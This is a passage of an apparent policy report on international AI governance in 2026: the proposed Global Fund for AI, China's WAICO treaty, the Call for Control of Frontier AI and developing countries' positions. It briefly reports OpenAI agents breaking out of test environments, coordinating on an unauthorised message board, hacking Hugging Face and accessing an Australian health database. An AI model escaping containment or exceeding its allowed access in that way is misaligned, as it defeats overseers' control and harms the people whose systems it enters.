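At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, thirty times the amount that negotiators had removed from the Compact. It would pay for digital skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. He had argued in his 2025 report on financing that such a fund would help give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

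The sum is small for the task. Divided equally among the G77's members, it would give each about $23 million. The South Centre brief cites industry estimates that a data centre in Asia and the Pacific costs at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt to build. At that price, a country's share would pay for about four megawatts and leave nothing for skills. Building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the global average.

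Even so, the fund would matter to a country like Senegal. The university in Dakar could use pooled computing time to train its Wolof model without building its own computing facilities, if export rules allowed access to the machines.

In April the Group of 77 noticed that the fund was missing from the co-chairs' plan and asked them to put it on the agenda. In July the group called for "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not name the fund. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI". Five months after Guterres announced the sum, the fund was still a proposal. The September call for sustained investment added no amount or timetable.

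The fund is vulnerable because it depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States, the richest potential donor, rejects a UN role in governing AI. China and the Gulf states could contribute, but they might prefer to offer equipment and training under their own names.

### The road to New York

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the smallest members of both the UN and the G77. Its ambassador will help decide which topics governments discuss, and a club of AI powers would probably not give her that influence.

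She and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors because, besides running the session, they must hold consultations on the "common understandings" that will feed into the Compact review in September 2027. The understandings will be the first text from the dialogue that governments have to agree on. The panel will contribute another annual report and briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance measures work.

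Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the dialogue's legitimacy comes from including every country, but that the more countries have to agree, the harder it is to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Sidgel advises developing countries to identify their priorities and settle common positions before the talks begin. They have a strong reason to start early, because the dialogue's present mandate covers only this one further session.

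### How Southern groups judged the dialogue

The Group of 77 described the architecture as built, treating the question of seats at the UN as largely settled. It wanted to judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries obtained "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". It also said that governments could provide "political direction" through the dialogue, a more ambitious role than the resolution gives it. This suggests that the group's members valued their seats. But in May the group was still demanding a part in decisions, so its satisfaction with the UN's new bodies does not mean it would accept a consultative place in some other regime.

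The South Centre was more demanding, telling the Geneva meeting that giving countries AI tools but not the ability to use them "does not amount to inclusion". Staff at the university in Dakar, for example, might have free accounts with an American chatbot but be unable to train a model in Wolof, test whether it was safe or keep it running. The centre wanted developing countries to help set standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation, and to control training data drawn from their populations. It also asked governments to make technology transfer mandatory, whereas the G77 had spoken in July of cooperation and voluntary finance.

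This view also holds that a vote is of little use without expertise at home. But capability takes many years to build, and if the leading states wrote binding rules in the meantime, a country without a vote would have no formal way to protect the laboratories it was trying to create.

Two coalitions of Southern campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in a statement dated 3 July (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They argued that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI "without the voice and power to shape and benefit from this paradigm". They were describing communities with neither voice nor power, rather than governments with a voice but no power. They concluded that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy".

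They therefore asked governments to end corporate impunity and "AI extractivism", to build publicly owned computing power for the world, and to apply the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. Giving their governments more influence over AI governance would meet few of these demands. Senegal, for example, could win a vote on the board of twelve and use it to attract a data centre even if people living nearby were worried about their water supply.

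The proposed fund shows how far apart the three positions are. If donors paid in $3 billion, the G77 would have much of what it asked for in July. The South Centre would want the money to build institutions and skills as well as buy access. The campaigners would ask who owned the computers, since governments might spend most of the money with the same few cloud companies.

Other observers disagreed about whether Geneva had given the South any influence. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion held under rules of anonymity two weeks after the session. Several participants thought the session was the first genuine chance for Southern governments to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Hickok and colleagues praised the session's inclusiveness but saw a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose.

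FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a discussion that made a more hopeful argument, that countries on the "demand side" of AI have leverage through their markets, labour, energy and public purchasing. It also cited the treaty banning landmines, which small and medium states won by working with campaigners. The leverage is real for a country with a large market, such as India or Brazil. The landmine treaty is weaker support, because the United States, China and Russia never joined it. A country that gives up landmines makes its own territory safer whatever those three do, but a country that renounced frontier AI would still be exposed to models trained in California or Beijing.

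## China's AI organisation and other alternatives, July 2025 to 2026

Nine days after the Geneva session ended, China and 28 other countries signed a treaty to found an AI organisation in Shanghai. Each member will have a vote, and the treaty places no requirements on the companies that train frontier models. Governments that never join could still benefit, because having an alternative lets them ask for more before they accept a role they dislike in another organisation.

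### Why an alternative helps

Economists call what a party can get without a deal its outside option. Suppose that, in the hypothetical assembly where Senegal advised a board of twelve, the board offers training and free safety assessments to every government that endorses its rules. If Senegal can't get such help elsewhere, it will probably accept, even though its seat carries no vote. If another organisation offers similar training and a vote, Senegal loses much less by refusing. The board then has to offer something more, such as a vote on chip exports, or do without Senegal's endorsement.

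This works only if the alternative supplies what the country needs and the board cares about losing the country. Training in Shanghai would not replace the 1,500 chips that the university in Dakar tried to buy. Senegal's departure would somewhat reduce the board's legitimacy, but Indonesia or Brazil could also turn a large market towards other suppliers. An alternative therefore gives the most help to countries that already have bargaining power.

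Cai and Guan supply part of this argument, though they don't make it outright. They say that many governments make "constrained choices" because they lack capital and depend on foreign technology, and that Southern states have "limited but meaningful agency". They also recommend clauses in cooperation agreements to prevent supplier lock-in. Without such clauses, a government might use a rival offer to win better terms once and then be unable to afford to switch again.

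### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on the global governance of AI. China proposed its new organisation later that month. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, relays a suggestion that the organisation is an offshoot of BRICS and its statement. The signatories of China's treaty only partly match the membership of BRICS. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran have signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are also BRICS members, are not among the 37 signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

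The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led largely by China and Russia, also adopted a declaration on AI. In the English version published by GMT8 Press (2025), its members support the UN's "core role in artificial intelligence decision-making". That is stronger than the central role in development cooperation that China obtained for the UN in its 2024 General Assembly resolution, although "decision-making" may be a translator's choice. The declaration also welcomes a capacity-building programme. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine governments but not India, which is a full member.

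Both groups choose their members, so in practice they are clubs, and Senegal belongs to neither. China, by contrast, proposed an organisation that any country could join.

### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a body that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability, provide training, and share open-source models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) later presented it as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The G77 had asked for such help many times, but through the UN.

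Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Secretary-General Guterres attended, although Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

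The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to China's foreign ministry (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, which needs three ratifications to enter into force, so reports in July that China had "launched" the organisation were somewhat premature.

### Membership, votes and money

Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria for membership, but each application needs the approval of the Council, the decision-making body in which every member takes part. The Council elects its chairperson at an annual plenary, taking geographical balance into account. Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of the members. The Council first seeks consensus and, if every effort to reach it fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

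If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of that size. If all 38 attended and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. If the 13 African countries on SESEC's list voted together, they could block a proposal that China and every other member supported, which they could not do in a consultative tier.

Magliveras points out that the organisation could start work with three members, two of which would make a quorum. If only two attended an early meeting and one abstained, the other could decide alone. He thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt if ratifications do not rise well above three.

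Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of payment and another for the least developed countries. Paying more does not bring extra votes. The organisation may also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund a body that discusses standards for its products. The UN's travel support for the Global Dialogue has a similar weakness. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

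The Secretariat will be based in Shanghai and carry out the Council's decisions. According to SESEC, members had not yet agreed on its leadership. That appointment could matter as much as the voting rule, because secretariats often prepare the papers and first drafts that small ministries have little time to rewrite.

| Question | The answer in WAICO |
|---|---|
| Who may speak? | All members, plus any states and intergovernmental organisations that the Council admits as observers |
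| Who decides? | The Council, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote |
| Who is bound? | Member states, mainly to pay their contributions; frontier developers have no duties |
| Who may inspect? | Nobody |
| Who benefits? | Members, through training, joint research and introductions to suppliers; China, through partners and customers |

### Equal votes, unequal members

The organisation formally has a single tier of members. Observers resemble a consultative tier, but observer states can apply for membership. The organisation reserves no seats for countries with advanced AI industries, whereas the board that Trager and colleagues proposed might.

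In practice, China's position differs from that of every other member. It wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and is the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier. Magliveras calls the organisation "a project devised and so far executed by one state".

Members have agreed to address AI risks together and to coordinate governance rules and technical standards, but only for civilian AI. None of the organisation's listed functions involves licensing, testing or inspecting frontier models. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) wrote that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. That assurance was probably meant for governments such as Indonesia's, but it applies equally to China and therefore to companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

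Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty. Suppose the Council then voted 30 to 8, with China against, to make developers of the largest models submit to outside tests. The measure would pass, but China could give notice and leave, and the organisation would lose its host and main source of technology. China gives up little by accepting an equal vote as long as the Council doesn't try to regulate Chinese companies. An equal vote on training programmes and shared standards is still worth having, but it doesn't extend to frontier AI.

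### What members would get

Sun and Zhou report three priorities for the organisation. The first is capacity-building, which would include training, technical cooperation and joint research. The organisation would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. Separately, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries training and seminars, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments by three experts. One of them, Veronika Blablová, suspects that the organisation mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries.

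The reported offers don't include a guaranteed amount of computing power. For the university in Dakar, the most useful Chinese contribution may be openly published models, which it can use without membership. Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download one and adapt it to Wolof. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempts to lead on governance would have little traction without high-quality models like these. It reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

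A model that large is hard to run without expensive equipment. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill eighteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing the university's Wolof text would require more. A smaller model would be more practical, but an open model of any size solves only part of the university's problem, because somebody must still sell or lend it the machines.

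### Who signed and who stayed away

Besides the BRICS members, the signatories include Pakistan, Vietnam, Malaysia, Kenya and Tanzania. Senegal signed on the first day. SESEC's list of 37 countries does not include Nigeria, Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia, Singapore or the Philippines. It covers fewer than a quarter of the G77's members, so the organisation can't claim to speak for the group.

Of the eleven G77 members that signed at Bletchley, three (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) also signed in Shanghai, roughly the same proportion as in the G77 as a whole. Attending a Western-led summit doesn't seem to have made countries much more or less likely to join China's organisation.

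Brazil was a founding signatory of the Shanghai agreement. The official announcement of the ceremony does not give Brazil's reasons, but its other choices suggest that it wanted to add a forum rather than change sides. It had sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, and its draft AI law resembles the EU's. The agreement does not require it to drop either position. If Western governments later offered Brazil a consultative seat, it could point to an organisation where it already has a vote.

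India's absence is more revealing. SESEC's report doesn't explain why India stayed out, but possible reasons include its own AI ambitions, its rivalry with China and its place in the proposed inner group for the AI summits. India was also absent from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's declaration, which had no voting rules or membership fees to object to, so it may be reluctant to join AI initiatives that China leads, even ones that would treat it as an equal. India also has less need than Senegal for China's AI organisation as an outside option, and in September 2026 it gave its own response to the calls for control of frontier AI.

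### One dependence for another?

Critics doubt that joining China's AI organisation would make developing countries more independent. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gradually shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He expects members to carry China's approach, which he says defers to state control of information, into more influential forums. Blablová puts less weight on documents and thinks norms may spread with Chinese infrastructure and models. She also thinks the membership gives China a dependable group of supporters at the UN.

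Neither prediction has had time to come true. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far. UN votes won't easily settle the matter, because many of these countries already agreed with China before they signed. Better evidence would be a member changing its standards or procurement rules to match China's after joining, particularly if it had previously preferred different ones.

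If the university in Dakar rents a Chinese model over the internet, the supplier can raise the price or cut off access. If it downloads the weights, nobody can take that version back. It would still depend on Chinese companies for better versions, and Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the same collection that those companies may struggle to keep funding them. A company that lets everyone use its weights can't charge much for the model. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones.

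The available reply comes from the organisers rather than from Brazil, Senegal or any other developing member. Sun and Zhou describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation among sovereign equals that remain free to work with third parties. This seems a fair description of the treaty, and Brazil's choices fit it. But legal freedom to use other suppliers is of limited value once a ministry has built its services on one company's system. Cai and Guan's contract clauses are meant to prevent that dependence.

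American policy also gives governments a reason to want a second supplier. Blablová mentions that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and suggests China might look like the more predictable partner. Depending on two rivals is usually safer than depending on one, if a country can switch between them.

China's support for countries seeking better seats also depends on its rivalry with the United States. In July 2026 the two countries were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If they agreed to run a deciding tier together, as the draft treaty on superintelligence proposes, China would have little reason to help other countries hold out for better seats. Senegal would keep its vote in the Shanghai organisation,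 but could no longer expect China to support it against the rules of the new treaty body.

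## Answers to the calls for control of frontier AI, September 2026

Two months after the signing in Shanghai, Norway and Finland asked for duties on the companies that build frontier models, which China's organisation does not provide. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came out on 21 September 2026 with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission. Only five of those countries belong to the G77. Two days later the Security Council met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and that week most speakers in the General Assembly's General Debate raised AI. Several developing countries agreed that somebody should control frontier AI but disagreed about who, and a few distrusted the whole idea.

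### What prompted the Call

In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode just as the General Assembly's new session opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This closely resembled early warning, which governments had dropped from the panel's tasks.

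On 23 September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and a signatory of the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no company that competes with OpenAI, so the incident supports the argument that countries without frontier developers need a say in controlling those developers. Such an agent could probably also get into a database in Dakar, where fewer people might notice.

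A week earlier, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had given his own reason for acting. He told a Norwegian news agency that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He was already in close contact with colleagues in other countries. The comparison makes a good case for intervening, but intervening in AI is harder for Norway. A government can usually stop an arms company because the factory is on its territory, and the leading AI laboratories are not in Norway.

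### Three requests

The signatories made three requests, which President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out in full:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
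3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first request is incomplete because a company cannot really make testing mandatory for itself when it can drop its own rule. Mandatory testing requires a law, and the most important laws would be American and Chinese. The signatories could instead keep untested models out of their own markets. That threat would be much stronger from the EU, which has a large market, than from Kenya.

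It is also unclear who would decide which evaluators are "qualified", and by what criteria. If a few established safety institutes approve each other's evaluators, a Kenyan regulator will still depend on foreign ones. A regional centre in Nairobi might eventually qualify if the criteria are public and any laboratory can apply.

The second request offers poorer countries the most. It addresses the lack of expertise that worried Bąk and colleagues. But access to evaluation could mean only receiving a summary of test results, in which case a regulator in Dakar would learn only that a model had passed. A laboratory shared by West African governments, with its own access to the model, could check whether the safeguards also worked in Wolof, a language the original testers might never have tried.

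The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That is a modest aim, because it does not require the gap to narrow. They did not mention computing power, finance or technology transfer, which the G77 has requested repeatedly since 2023, or rule out restrictions on chip exports.

### Membership and votes

The signatories addressed their third request to all UN members, so they evidently wanted every government to help consider the new institution. They did not specify whether every government would belong to it, how members would vote, or whether states with frontier companies would have reserved places. They asked governments only to explore the idea, so a government could do so and then reject it. The wording would fit a universal body with one vote per country, the two-country Executive Council in the draft treaty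 on superintelligence, or the board of twelve that Senegal advised in the invented assembly.

Suppose the institution exists, and a laboratory in California finds that its new model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. The laboratory reports the result, the institution confirms it, and states meet to decide on a response. The rules for that meeting could put Senegal in three very different positions:

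- All members attend and can ask for a delay in the model's release by a two-thirds vote. Senegal has a small but real share in the decision.
- The board of twelve meets alone and briefs everyone else afterwards. Senegal has less than a consultative seat, because it cannot even give advice in time.
- All members attend, but only the American government can act against the company. Senegal and Germany are then both advisers.

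The threshold for calling an emergency meeting may matter more than the meeting itself. Whoever sets it decides when states meet and over which dangers. Governments might easily agree on a threshold for help with biological weapons, but some developing countries might also want one for disinformation or fraud. A threshold could also stay in place for years, whereas a meeting might last a day. A country with few diplomats would therefore probably do better to bargain for a vote on thresholds than for a seat at the meeting.

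The signatories left all this open, so the Call is not a tiered proposal. Governments did not accept or refuse a consultative seat by choosing whether to sign it.

### The signatories

| Group | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| G77 members | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), William Ruto (Kenya), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
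| European countries and the European Commission | Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Petteri Orpo and Alexander Stubb (Finland), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
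| Others | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye) |

The Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The difference is poor evidence that another country had joined, because the list without von der Leyen has 21 names, two of them Finnish.

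Other leaders can still join the Call, but supporting a similar text does not count as joining it. On 9 November, for example, Canada published a separate statement, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its first sentence pairs safety with access, committing to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

Five G77 members signed the Call at its launch, a small share of the group. Only three of the eleven members that had signed at Bletchley Park (Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were among them. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria were among the eight that did not sign. The comparison with Bletchley is a little unfair to Norway and Finland, because Britain had months to prepare its summit. Støre was in touch with other leaders five days before the launch, and some governments may have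 had little time to consider the text.

The five are also not typical of the group. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich. None of the least developed countries signed, and neither did any country in Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent AI powers. Russia is not among the Call's supporters either, so the Call began without any of the Security Council's five permanent members. Most of its supporters are middle-sized powers that would have to bargain for a place in a deciding tier. On this issue, countries do not divide neatly into Northern insiders and Southern outsiders. Germany has a much better chance of getting a place than Kenya, but for now both are asking the United States and China to accept limits.

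### Reasons for signing and staying away

The 22 gave their shared reasons in a joint text: recent incidents, and warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace control. Their national reasons are harder to establish. Trusted evaluation has an obvious appeal for Kenya, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates may expect to be among the states that a new institution would convene. Both explanations are guesses based on the countries' circumstances.

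At least three signatories of the Call (Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan) had also signed China's treaty in July. A government could sensibly sign the treaty for a vote in the Shanghai organisation and the Call for its proposed control over frontier developers, since the organisation offers no such control and the Call does not promise a vote.

Of the absentees, the United States stated its views most plainly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An institution that set standards and enabled verification would be global governance. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global agreement of his own during Britain's presidency of the G20.

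India's position is less clear. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, India and Brazil both signed a declaration that week on multilateralism and UN reform with the EU, Canada and Australia, so India was evidently not avoiding joint texts with Western governments. The subject or wording of the Call may have put them off, or perhaps nobody asked them in time. It is equally unclear why the names of 120 or more other G77 members are missing.

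### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting of ministers on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

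The Security Council is the UN's clearest example of a tiered body. Its fifteen members vote, five of them can veto, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Other governments may speak if the Council invites them, but they have no vote. If the Council ever made rules for frontier AI, Senegal would be in a purely consultative tier, while the United States and China could each veto any rule. Pakistan and DR Congo held elected seats in 2026, so they spoke that day as voting members without a veto. But France had called the meeting as a briefing, so the ministers were there to give speeches and had nothing to vote on.

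Four outside speakers made proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.
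- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
- Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and called for wider use of open-source tools.

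All four supported better reporting of incidents, and developing countries could easily agree if they received the reports. Altman's secure channels would connect governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Somebody would have to choose which governments to include, and the need for secrecy has always been one of the arguments for letting a small tier of countries make the decisions. Senegal, for example, might learn of a dangerous flaw in its hospital software only after the countries in the channel had fixed theirs.

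The narrow agreements Amodei proposes would be easier to open to all countries. Senegal, for example, could be a full party to a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and lose nothing. But an agreement that all countries can support is unlikely to cover what they disagree about most, such as chip exports. In principle, any state could use his proposed verification systems to check a commitment, but in practice it would need evaluators.

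Two of the speakers made concentrated power part of the safety problem. Bengio named it as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the asymmetry between a few countries and the rest of the world. The G77 had been making a similar complaint since May. But Delangue's remedy was to spread the tools, which would also benefit his company, whose business is hosting open models. None of the four speakers proposed a voting rule or a list of members for the bodies that would run their schemes.

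The two governments with the most power over frontier models took opposite positions. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance. The two countries still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Such a deal could make everyone safer, but it could also let Washington and Beijing define an incident first, and other governments might find that definition hard to change later. The two countries would then form the deciding tier alone, with no consultative tier for other governments.

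### Pakistan and the "handful of capitals"

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the fullest answer from a developing country. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he wanted people to stay in control at every stage of AI's design and development, and to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. That goes further than the Call, whose signatories did not ask for a limit on speed, so Pakistan is not one of the governments that care only about access.

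Dar's condition was that the leaders should not set the limits alone. He argued that if a few countries set the pace at the frontier while restrictions held others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a means of exclusion. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so decisions about managing them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

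Dar was not discussing any particular plan, but his statement comes close to rejecting the principle behind the more exclusive ones. In May the G77 had demanded a part in decision-making, which an offer of one or two seats might satisfy. Dar, however, objected to a handful of capitals making the decisions, which certainly describes a group of two and probably a group of twelve. He wanted open and representative forums under the UN, with universal participation. That need not mean equal votes on everything, and he might accept a larger council elected by all UN members.

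His warning about gatekeeping contains two complaints that a designer could treat separately, one about who sets the pace and the other about restrictions on everyone behind the leaders. A small board that licensed only the largest training runs would not address the first complaint but might largely avoid the second, since the university in Dakar could still buy its 1,500 chips. If a universal assembly voted for strict chip controls, everyone would have a say, but the university would still be without its chips. The small board could be the better choice for a country trying to catch up, although the country would have to trust the board not to extend its rules later.

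Pakistan has long experience with this kind of argument because it has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states. Dar also had military AI in mind, and asked for confidence-building measures to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. His government thus dislikes restrictions for reasons of security as well as development, and a poor country without Pakistan's rivalries might give more weight to the safety benefits.

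Dar wanted universal forums under the UN, but in the same speech he praised China's organisation, which is outside the UN system. He may see it as an addition to the UN's work, as the organisation's founders do. But it could become another small group whose standards affect countries that never joined.

### DR Congo and the two Rahmans

At the same meeting, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, and should not simply receive standards and norms they had not adequately helped to create (Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

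Wagner shared the critics' concern about rules that spread from the leaders to everyone else, but the word "adequately" leaves room for negotiation. A government might consider sixty days to comment on a draft adequate or inadequate depending on how often the board accepted its amendments. Her prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, was more specific in the General Debate, where she supported the UN's Global Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building. DR Congo was missing from the Kigali declaration in 2025, but in this debate she made the bargaining argument that suits it best by linking AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt.

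Bangladesh's contribution is easy to misread because two men named Rahman spoke about AI in different roles. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm, but he was chairing the Assembly's debate at the time, so his questions do not represent a national position. He did not ask who makes the rules, unless he meant accountability to cover that.

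Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said on 24 September that he did not want today's digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Bangladesh's diplomats had asked for much the same during the Compact talks in 2024. They had also wanted digital sovereignty, so the emphasis on access in one short speech doesn't show that the country had stopped caring about control.

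### Positions in the General Debate

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which takes the figure from the UN's news service. Khalilur Rahman also cited 128. The count measures little besides attention, because a leader who praised AI tutors is counted the same as one who demanded a treaty.

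The table groups some of the governments by what they seem to want from a deciding tier. Most of the statements come from Jahangir and Hendrix's selection of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers, so the table shows the range of views rather than how common each is. Every entry in the last column is an inference, since none of these governments has had to respond to a board of twelve.

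| Aim | Governments | Likely view of a twelve-member board |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that all states help to make | Barbados, Pakistan, Türkiye | Too small, unless all states first agreed on its powers |
| A share for a region or group of countries | South Africa, DR Congo, the Bahamas | Acceptable only with seats or an early part in drafting |
| Freedom to develop AI in their own way | India, Nigeria, Argentina | Suspicious of its restrictions, even if they had a vote |
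| Access to technology | Bangladesh | Dependent on what the board supplied or blocked |

### Argentina, India and Nigeria

President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed early regulation of any kind. He argued that government control over AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Anyone designing a governance proposal would have to answer this objection differently from Dar's similar complaint about gatekeeping, because Dar might accept limits if enough countries helped set them, while Milei would object even if all 193 UN members voted for them.

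He offered companies tax incentives and limited liability when they operate with AI agents. The offer of limited liability came two months after agents attacked Hugging Face, and it shows how a country outside a safety regime could attract the work the regime was meant to control. Podar and colleagues feared that poorer countries would become dumping grounds against their will, but Argentina's government sees the same business as an opportunity. This weakens the assumption that a country in the lower tier will want protection.

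India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and strategies for using them. He also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South. India has been willing to discuss safety, having signed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted the New Delhi summit. But a threshold that triggers an international meeting might one day apply to an Indian model, so India can't be sure, as Senegal can, that such a rule would leave its own companies unaffected.

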